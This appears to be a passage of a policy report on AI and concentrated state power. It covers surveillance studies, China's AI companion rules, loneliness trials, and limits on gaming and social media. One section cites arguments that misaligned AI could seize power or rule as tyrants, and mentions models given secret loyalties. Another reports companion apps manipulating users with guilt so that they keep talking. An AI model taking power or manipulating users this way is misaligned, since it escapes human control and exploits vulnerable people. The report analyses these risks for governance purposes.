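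Caplan wrote long before today's AI, but AI could plausibly help with succession. A system trained to carry out a founder's wishes would not age, and it could screen potential leaders for signs of doubt.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5% chance of emerging within a thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year, though the danger would be higher in the years when the necessary technology arrived. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rates such an outcome as less likely than some other global catastrophes, but with great uncertainty. No such government has ever existed, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases.

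Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of disaster could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". This challenges Bostrom's case for global governance, but it depends on the other dangers being small. In the same post, Caplan lists AI among the usual catastrophic risks and says that only nuclear war gives him pause. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction could reasonably accept a larger risk of tyranny to prevent it. An international agreement on AI chips would also fall far short of world government, since each country would keep its own army, courts and leaders.

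### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI already strengthens an authoritarian state. They collected news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 and matched them with government purchases from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

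Places with more unrest may differ in other ways, such as how fast their economies are growing, so the researchers also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest on a given day, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, but is unlikely to change police budgets directly.

To see whether the technology worked, they checked if weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more of the technology. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a figure typically varies.

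| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do police buy more facial recognition after unrest? | When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.35 to 0.38 for unrest linked to the weather |
| Does it reduce later unrest? | One standard deviation more in past purchases cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter |
| Does it work better with new cameras? | Yes. Buying both cut the effect by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest |
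| Do the suppliers benefit? | Two years after a first police contract that followed unrest, firms had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and they became three times as likely to start exporting |

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the results just reflect better-run local governments. Police departments that bought facial recognition also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the recruits had desk jobs. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a state can keep control with fewer people, although it still needed some.

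The finding that facial recognition reduces unrest is less certain than the finding that police buy it. Of the four main estimates for facial recognition alone, two are statistically significant at the usual 5% level and two only at the 10% level. News reports also miss some unrest, though counts based on them were similar to those from Radio Free Asia. Beraja and colleagues say that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI. Fewer protests over several years also do not show that a government can stay in power permanently.

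The effect on companies may matter more in the long run. In this industry, political repression helped to pay for innovation, some of it in products for ordinary commercial customers. Economists have often expected autocracies to fall behind in technology, partly because entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize what they build. A regime that can keep up with its rivals through such funding has less need to expose its future leaders to the outside world, and that exposure was one of Caplan's main reasons for hope.

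### Similar systems in democracies

Democracies use some of the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems: Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras in the United States, police facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam, the Lavender system that Israel's military used to identify targets in Gaza, a policing platform in Xinjiang, and face payment on the Moscow metro. It traces each system from idea to current use, drawing on official documents, audits, leaks and investigative journalism.

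They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but they found many of the same ones in both. These included police use of data collected for other purposes, gaps in the law, and unenforced safeguards. For example, officers who search Flock's records have to log a reason, but investigations found that the entries were often too vague to audit. The cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and responsibility is split between the company, the police, and the businesses and residents' associations that own the data.

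The study shows that an elected government can acquire the tools of an authoritarian one, but not how often this happens or whether it keeps anyone in power. The researchers chose surveillance and policing systems, and left the features that might restrain such systems for later research. The Amsterdam case suggests why those features matter. The city formally abandoned its welfare-fraud model after audits found bias, and this was the only one of the six systems to end that way. The American and British systems were still expanding, like the Russian and Chinese ones.

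### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, an economist who wants governments to favour pro-worker AI, and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty survives only between two extremes of state power. These are the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect people's rights, and the "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain. Between them, the state and society can both grow stronger, as long as neither gets far ahead of the other.

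A weaker state is not always safer. Bullock and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of decisions, could leave a state either too weak or too powerful. Private groups could use it to hide their finances, create false identities and flood public agencies with more activity than officials could follow. Governments could use it to watch everyone cheaply.

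Cheap monitoring would change the effect of many existing laws, which rely on officials overlooking small breaches. In 2022 Tesla recalled self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. The software made every breach visible to the regulator. If AI exposed every breach of a country's minor laws, nearly everyone would be guilty of something, and a government could choose whom to punish.

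The corridor has no agreed boundaries. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson class China as a despotic Leviathan. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School finds little in Chinese society that could counterbalance the Party, yet concludes that China has so far stayed inside the corridor. The disagreement is partly explained by Bequelin's main concern, which is the conditions for economic development.

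A government can tell whether it is adding a check along with a new power, even if it can't measure how close that power would bring it to catastrophe. For example, the FRONTIER Act would subject its halt orders to court review, whereas the Trump administration's unpublished framework for new models gives the public little chance to check officials.

### When protective rules help surveillance

Companies often have to collect information about vulnerable users to protect them. Rules for AI companions, including China's, can involve checking users' identities, watching for signs of distress and contacting guardians. A government could also use each of these measures to find its critics.

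| Measure | How it protects users | What critics might fear | Closest documented precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or age check | Keeps children away from services meant for adults | Police could attach a name to a private conversation | By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents over protests after identifying them through the metro's face-payment system |
| Emotion monitoring | Finds users who may be at risk of suicide | Officials could look for anger at the government | The Xinjiang policing platform treated emotions and changes in facial expression as grounds for suspicion |
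| Contact with guardians | Brings help in an emergency | Officials could map a user's relationships and put pressure on relatives | China's imperial *baojia* system grouped households for taxation and control |

None of these precedents involves an AI companion, and the last predates AI by centuries. The Moscow case is the most relevant because the city introduced face payment as a convenience for passengers. Sania and colleagues report that many people who had joined earlier protests were also arrested before major holidays, though they had not yet done anything. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its limits.

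China's government has more to gain from the conversations than from the identity checks. According to Bequelin's essay in The Ideas Letter, it can already get people's locations, contacts, spending and political views from commercial platforms. AI companions could add what people say only when they think nobody else will know. Surveillance would also make the protection less effective, because a teenager who thinks the police might read a conversation has a reason not to mention suicidal thoughts.

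Careful design can reduce the danger. An independent service could confirm that a user is over 18 without telling the company the user's name. A phone could look for signs of a crisis itself and send nothing unless the user's life seemed at risk. A guardian's details could stay encrypted until an emergency. But a government could later order companies to remove these protections, so users would also need courts willing to stop it.

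### Private power

The danger of concentrated power would remain if AI were left to companies. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) calls it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to develop AGI without public consent, and doubts that a board of directors can adequately represent society. The chief executive of a leading laboratory could also give a model secret loyalties or restrict the best AI to a small group.

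Companies have no armies or prisons, so it would be harder for them than for a government to keep power by force. But a government can use what companies build. Platforms collect personal data to sell advertising, and officials can demand it. Bequelin cites US officials asking technology companies for the details of people who had criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement online. Weak privacy rules for companies can therefore strengthen the state as well.

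### Checks that allow someone to refuse

*AI-enabled coups* recommends measures that would limit both governments and companies. Developers would have independent experts check their AI systems for secret loyalties. Governments would require military AI to obey the law rather than a particular leader, and would avoid relying on one supplier. Several institutions would have access to the most capable systems, so no small group could use them alone.

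These checks would replace some of the protection people provide by refusing orders, but only if they worked in practice. Israel's military says its analysts verify the targets Lavender suggests. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each, checking whether the target was male. That gave them little chance to find a reason to refuse.

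Legislators would also need to introduce the checks early. While a government still depends on soldiers and officials, those people can help enforce a court ruling against it. Once AI has replaced most of them, judges may have nobody to enforce their rulings.

### Could AI make authoritarian states less secure?

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI no longer has to fear that they will mutiny, but has to trust the AI. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader on the LessWrong forum argues that this would make it easier for misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its owner's) to seize power for itself, because someone carrying out a coup could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control.

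In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) similarly argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to AI that no law can hold to account. Punishment can deter a disloyal official, but not a software agent. Veitch expects states to lose control of their own functions as they build such agents into their basic work. This is mostly an argument from legal theory, and Veitch gives no example of an authoritarian government that has lost power in this way.

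The evidence from China suggests the opposite for simpler tools such as facial recognition, which has no goals of its own and helped the police. AI could therefore strengthen authoritarian governments for years before more autonomous systems threatened them. Those systems might then replace the governments and rule their citizens as tyrants.

The threat does give rulers a selfish reason to prevent loss of control over AI, which may be one reason Xi Jinping and democratic leaders both say that humans must stay in charge of it. That shared interest could support an agreement on testing dangerous models, but it is much less likely to produce limits on how governments use AI against their own citizens.

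## Do rules on AI companions reduce isolation?

China's rules on AI companions require companies to collect users' ages and emergency contacts and to monitor their emotions. Users lose some privacy as a result, and they benefit only if the rules make them safer or less isolated. The rules can reduce isolation only if some kinds of AI companion use cause it and the rules change those kinds of use.

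### Whether companions make people lonelier

In the best-known early trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Loneliness fell very slightly over the month (a coefficient of −0.02), and so did time spent with other people (also −0.02). Every group used the chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays or the weather, could explain both changes. People who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations.

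A larger French trial had the comparison group that this one lacked. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, and those who talked to AI enjoyed it but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. This is the strongest evidence that emotional use of AI can cause isolation. However, these participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a companion may get more from it.

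A British trial helps explain why people might keep talking to AI companions even when it does them no good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered an open-weight model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the more relationship-seeking settings, it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

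At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Users of the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and almost 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Social health, a measure combining loneliness and contact with others, did not differ significantly between users of the warmer and colder versions (0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero). Dependence can therefore grow while loneliness stays the same, and a rule could reduce dependence without changing loneliness.

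Whether rules on AI companions reduce isolation depends largely on what the chatbot replaces. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Some texted a random fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot designed as an ideal friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, although the chatbot expressed more empathy and improved people's moods. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

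The human pairs had some advantages. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that they had met briefly in the laboratory beforehand and that few of the students were very lonely to begin with. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who have nobody to text.

More favourable results tend to come from shorter or weaker studies. In experiments described by Knowledge at Wharton, 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and the benefit recurred when people chatted daily for a week. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Controlled evidence for this age group is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials totalling 190 people and estimates a large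 reduction in loneliness, but the margin of error is wide enough to include both an enormous benefit and a serious harm.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested a companion app, which most of the larger trials did not. For three weeks, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The study found no significant overall effect on social health, but participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships, whether positive or negative.

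These findings conflict less than they seem to, because chatting with an AI companion can ease loneliness for an evening but increase it over a month if it replaces time with friends.

Few trials last longer than a month, so evidence on longer use comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But almost two-thirds of the users had dropped out, and the second survey measured chatbot use and social contact at the same time, so either could have come first.

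*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence that social chatbot use and loneliness each predict the other. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt disconnected later turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they felt.

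Chinese officials and journalists often rely on simpler surveys. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025. Over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to people. It is unclear whether the 20% refers to all the children, which would be at least 1,700, or only to those who had used AI, which could be little more than 1,000. Either number is worrying, but a survey taken once can't show which children AI has drawn away from their friends and which had few friends already.

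Randomised studies suggest that regular emotional conversations with AI slightly harm ordinary adults. They provide very little evidence about children, or about the very isolated people whom companions might help most.

### What the Chinese rules cover

Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* translates the rules in full. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to provide "continuous emotional interaction". Customer service, work assistants, study tools and question-answering services are exempt unless they provide such interaction.

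That boundary is hard to draw, because people confide in general-purpose chatbots too. According to Singer and Sheehan, Hong Yanqing, the law professor who helps write Chinese standards, has proposed treating a conversation as emotional if it meets two of three conditions. The conditions are that the system actively recognises the user's emotions, that the results change its replies, and that it has a "structured empathetic style". Under this test, the same chatbot could be exempt while helping with a spreadsheet and regulated ten minutes later, when the user starts talking about a divorce.

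The exemption also covers tools that may add to loneliness without offering companionship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that blocked AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the others for a single day. More than 84% of them used AI mostly for productivity. Two weeks without it reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference was 0.16. Participants in the two-week group also saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot.

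An effect of 0.10 is small. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person who gave up AI for two weeks will be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving it up made no difference. The effect could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, and a rule limited to AI companions would not address it.

### Dependence, reminders and exits

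Article 8 of the rules forbids providers to cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and harm their real relationships. It has better evidence behind it than most of the other measures. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people on AI that constantly affirms the user's views. After three weeks, participants were nearly as likely to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real social lives. Given a choice of styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. A company that made its chatbot less flattering might therefore lose customers to one that didn't, which is a good reason for a rule that applies to every company.

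It is hard to decide how much catering is excessive. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while the most effusive version put people off. A regulator who banned only the most extreme behaviour would miss the versions that people become most attached to. The median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28 on the same scale.

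The two-hour reminder is much easier to enforce but probably does less. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for an average of five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. If conversations this short can make people lonelier, as the French trial suggests, most of the harm will occur long before the reminder appears. The rule also counts only continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion over breakfast, on the bus and for an hour in bed may never see the reminder. The reminder could help someone who talks from midnight until four, though China's experience with time limits on video games is a better guide to whether they would stop.

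Under Article 19, a provider must end the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes by trying to make users feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something, or role-playing physical restraint. These tactics kept people talking longer. Users lose nothing of value from a ban on them, and an inspector can test compliance by typing "goodbye".

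### Children and older people

The rules forbid companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, and require a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use any other kind of companion. Companies must also provide a "minor mode" with time limits and regular reminders of the real world, and let guardians block particular characters. The trials were done on adults, so they can't show whether these restrictions are wise. The case for the restrictions is based on caution, and on the idea that teenagers are still learning how to deal with people who disagree with them.

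The December 2025 draft had treated children more leniently and older people more strictly. The table compares the final rules with the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that imitates human traits and interacts emotionally | Only continuous emotional interaction |
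| User clearly intends suicide | A human operator takes over, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Companions allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; under-14s need consent for other companions |
| Older people | No simulated relatives | No such ban |
| After two hours | Reminder to stop for a while | Reminder to keep an eye on the time |
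| Training AI on users' chats | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Guardian's power to delete a minor's chats | Yes | Not included |

Some of these changes mainly helped companies, especially the softening of the rule on training data, which Singer and Sheehan had expected. Others gave users more freedom. A widower may now talk to an imitation of his late wife, which might comfort him or keep him from meeting anyone else. Dropping the guardian's power to delete chats removed a conflict that Geopolitechs had raised, in which a parent erases years of conversations that a 15-year-old wants to keep.

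A provider must send the provincial internet regulator a security assessment when it launches a companion, makes major changes to it, or passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers training data, crisis measures, complaints, protections for children and older people, how many users there are, their ages and their hours of use. It doesn't cover loneliness, so officials will learn from these reports how long people spend with their companions but not whether the same people have stopped seeing their friends.

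### Finding the users in crisis

Under Article 13, if a provider finds that a user has "extreme emotions", the chatbot must offer comfort and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Suppose a companion app has 10 million users, of whom 0.1%, or 10,000, are in crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000 users, it produces 99,900 false alarms. Because so few users are in crisis, only about one alarm in twelve is real, even though the detector sounds very accurate.

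The company can make the detector stricter or add a second check, such as asking the user directly. In the last row below, the second check confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | People missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 6,000 | 9,990 | 4,000 | 38% |
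| First detector, then a second check | 8,100 | 4,995 | 1,900 | 62% |

All these rates are invented, and a second check would do less well if it made the same mistakes as the first, for example by taking song lyrics or a scene in a role-play as a plan. But the example shows why the response should depend on the evidence. If the alarm is false, a comforting message does little harm, but a phone call to a student's mother does a good deal more, and the student may never mention sadness to the chatbot again. The Chinese rules make this distinction, since a company has to call someone only after a clear statement of intent, but they may therefore miss people who never state their intentions.

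The numbers also make it easier to understand why the human takeover was removed. If all 108,900 alarms in the first row arrived in one month and each took an employee half an hour, the company would need about 340 full-time staff. The draft's takeover would have applied only to explicit cases, so the company would have needed fewer staff, but they would have needed training for very difficult conversations. Singer and Sheehan also cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

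Crisis intervention might save lives, so it could be worth having even if it didn't make anyone else less lonely. It is also one of the few measures in the rules that put the user in touch with another person.

### The companies' response

*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three of China's largest AI apps withdrew the features that let users create their own characters by the time the rules took effect on 15 July. Tencent removed the feature from Yuanbao in June. Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable humanlike and user-created characters on 10 July, and ByteDance's Doubao said its characters would go offline on 15 July. Doubao users could view their old data until 15 October, but Qwen users were to lose access to their characters' settings and previous conversations.

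The rules did not require this. Adults may still have virtual partners, and many of the characters were tutors or assistants, which the rules exempt unless they provide continuous emotional interaction. Doubao attributed its decision to "product function adjustments", so the main evidence linking it to the rules is the timing, which is hard to explain otherwise.

A likely reason companies removed user-made characters is that they can't know in advance what a character will become. A tutor may turn into a girlfriend after a few weeks of conversation, and the person talking to it may be 16. To keep the feature, each company would have had to check ages, monitor conversations and prepare for emergencies, and because the feature was only one part of a general assistant, it was cheaper to remove it for everyone.

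Users protested at the loss of their chat histories. The British trial suggests that some of the distress was real, since 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI after only a month. Although the rules treat emotional dependence as a danger, they do nothing to ease the loss except require a provider to give notice before it ends a service. They would count as a success only if an adult who had relied on a Doubao character called friends more often after 15 July, rather than moving to another app or having less company.

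The withdrawals show that the state can, within weeks and with modest fines, change what millions of people can use. They also show that a narrow rule can have broad effects when companies decide that the safest way to comply is to stop offering the service.

### California's reliance on lawsuits

California's SB-243 overlaps with the Chinese rules. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to direct people at risk of self-harm to suicide prevention services. Companies must also remind users every three hours to take a break, but only those they know to be minors, according to Geopolitechs, whereas China's reminder applies to adults too. California also requires safeguards against sexual content for minors but does not ban virtual partners for them.

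The larger difference is that California relies mainly on lawsuits by users, while China relies mainly on its regulator. California's approach gives companies less reason to remove a harmless feature for everyone, but more reason to guard against rare user deaths.

The most publicized cases all involve deaths. A Florida mother's suit against Character.AI and Google ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. Such cases have a transcript, a date and an undisputed injury.

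Loneliness leaves no such evidence. If a chatbot raises average loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, no individual user can prove that it made them lonelier, because their score could easily have changed that much for another reason. Companies may therefore respond to lawsuits by trying to prevent suicides while doing almost nothing about isolation. A regulator can act on a rise in average loneliness, but only if it measures loneliness among users.

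### A study that would settle the question

China's ban on virtual partners applies only to users under 18, so researchers could estimate its effect on loneliness by comparing people a few months younger than 18 with people a few months older. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a difference between them would probably be due to the ban. Researchers would need to study apps that still offer virtual partners to adults, and they would have to allow for teenagers who lie about their age.

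A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. China's regulators would have to grant an exemption for it, since a provider can't legally withhold the two-hour reminder from a comparison group. It would be simpler to run it in California with adults, to whom the three-hour reminder doesn't apply. The trial should recruit people who already use a companion and assign them at random to one of five groups:

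- the companion as it is now
- the same companion with a two-hour reminder
- a less relationship-seeking version
- no companion
- no companion, but an introduction to another participant to text each day

The researchers would measure loneliness and time spent with other people for a year, including among participants who stopped using the app. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, they would need about 1,600 people in each group. But if only one user in ten ever talks for two hours without a break, an effect of 0.10 on those users averages 0.01 across the whole group, and the trial would need about 157,000 people per group. Testing the reminder only on people who regularly talk for that long would be far cheaper.

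The trial should also include enough very isolated people to report their results separately. If the less relationship-seeking version reduced loneliness and the reminder had no effect, regulators should focus on enforcing the ban on inducing dependence. If isolated people became lonelier without their companions, even with the daily texts, withdrawals like those of July 2026 would be harming the people the rules are meant to protect.

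## What earlier limits on games and social media achieved

China's rules on AI companions have been in force for less than five months, too short to show whether they change how people live. China and South Korea have much longer experience of limiting children's gaming, and Australia has tried to keep under-16s off social media since December 2025.

For any of these limits to help children, companies had to comply, children had to spend less time on the service without moving to another that was just as bad, and their wellbeing had to improve. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a company can close a million accounts, but the same children may still be using its app a week later.

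### China's limits on gaming

From November 2019, China required online game companies to limit players under 18 to 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and to block them between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. A child's maximum in an ordinary week fell from 10.5 hours to 3.

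Each company has to verify every player's identity, record their age and lock minors out when their time is up. This check identifies the account's owner, who may not be the person playing. A child who logs in with a parent's details is treated as an adult and can play without a time limit.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2019 rule with records of 7 billion hours of play in China. The records came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games, and covered the 11 weeks before the rule and the 11 weeks after it. The researchers counted play as heavy if an account was active for more than four hours a day on six days of the week.

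Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88% of accounts in an average week, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything less than a doubling of the odds of heavy play as too small to matter, and the odds rose by 14%. Belgium, Poland and Sweden saw larger increases over the same weeks, so there is little reason to think the rule backfired.

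At reviewers' request, Zendle and colleagues ran the same comparison for the stricter 2021 rule, without registering the analysis in advance. Average play again rose, from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week.

The study's main limitation is that Unity's records don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If their share of play in the Unity data was similar, minors contributed about 6 minutes to the weekly average of 1.64 hours. If they had all halved their play, the average would have fallen by about 3 minutes. It rose by 7 minutes instead, and similar rises in other countries suggest that the rule did not cause the increase. The rule could therefore have worked well on children without a visible effect in the data.

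Tencent's figure dates from after the 2019 rule took effect, so minors' share of play may have been higher before. But the study could not have detected even a large fall in minors' play unless their earlier share was several times higher than that figure. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults' play could be hiding a fall among minors, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data don't support that conclusion, but the study does show that the rule produced no large fall in total play in this part of the market.

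It also suggests that children might have evaded the rule by borrowing adults' accounts, which would have made those accounts busier without any rush to create new ones. New installations fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million, which fits this explanation but also others. To include players who disguised their location, the researchers followed 10,000 Chinese accounts even if they later appeared to be abroad, and found no fall in heavy play among them either.

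Another possibility is that companies complied unevenly. Tencent says it enforces the limits, but Unity's data come mostly from small developers, which may number in the tens of thousands and often can't afford reliable identity checks. If children switched from Tencent's games to those of small developers, play in the Unity data would have risen even if children were playing less overall.

The study did not measure wellbeing, and fewer hours of play would not necessarily have improved it. Researchers disagree about whether heavy gaming is a disorder, a symptom of other problems or a way of coping with them. Large studies have found that total playing time explains little of the difference in wellbeing between players.

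### South Korea's night-time ban

South Korea's "Cinderella law" banned online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and early morning from 2011 to 2021. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of children's own reports which suggested that the law did not reduce play. Such reports are often inaccurate and could miss a small shift in play from midnight to the afternoon, but they give little reason to expect that children slept much more, which is the best result to hope for from such a law.

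The law also lost much of its reach within ten years, even where children made no effort to evade it. It applied mainly to games on computers, and by the time South Korea repealed it, many teenagers were playing on their phones. The country kept a separate scheme that lets families ask game companies to limit a particular child's hours.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers ten major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty for breaking the age limit. The law also lets children watch videos without logging in.

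Companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. By March they had blocked or removed more than 300,000 others. But one child can have several accounts and can open another after losing one. The regulator also warned, in a passage quoted by EducationHQ, that these counts do not establish whether companies took reasonable steps.

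Surveys of the children are more informative. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers that the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, gave shortly before the law took effect and about three months later.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
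| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Believed that most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not after it. Most of these children still used the platforms without one, and only 3% of all the children surveyed had an account before the law and no longer used the platforms at all. Children reported using social media as often as before, with about three in five using it daily.

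Few children needed an elaborate trick to keep an account. Children who still had one could give more than one reason, and half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. An account that listed their age as 16 or over was a reason for 37%, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. In AAP's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), one 15-year-old said she got back into Instagram by scanning her mother's ID.

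Some children may have moved to other services. Use of Pinterest, which the regulator did not count as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of Reddit also rose, although it is restricted. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly. However, the survey had no comparison group outside Australia, and its first round ran into the summer holidays while the second took place during term. The season could explain part of the rise in messaging, and a child who messages friends instead of scrolling through videos may be better off.

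eSafety found no significant change in sleep, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. About 65% of children said the law had not affected them, 20% said it had affected them negatively and 12% positively. Before it took effect, 44% had expected a negative effect, so the law hurt fewer children than had feared it.

We can learn very little from the survey's average scores about whether leaving social media is good for children, because only 13% of the children lost all their accounts. If losing every account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, a substantial benefit, the average across all the children would rise by just 0.04. The smallest statistically significant change in average scores in the survey was 0.09.

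Independent studies also found little change in use. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* describes research in which more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, many through their own accounts and others through alternative or shared ones. Hannah Jarman, a researcher at Deakin University, told AAP that more than nine in ten of the 12- to 17-year-olds she surveyed during the first eight months reported no change. Her sample includes 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law doesn't cover, so her figure probably understates the law's effect a little.

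### Slow enforcement and stronger penalties

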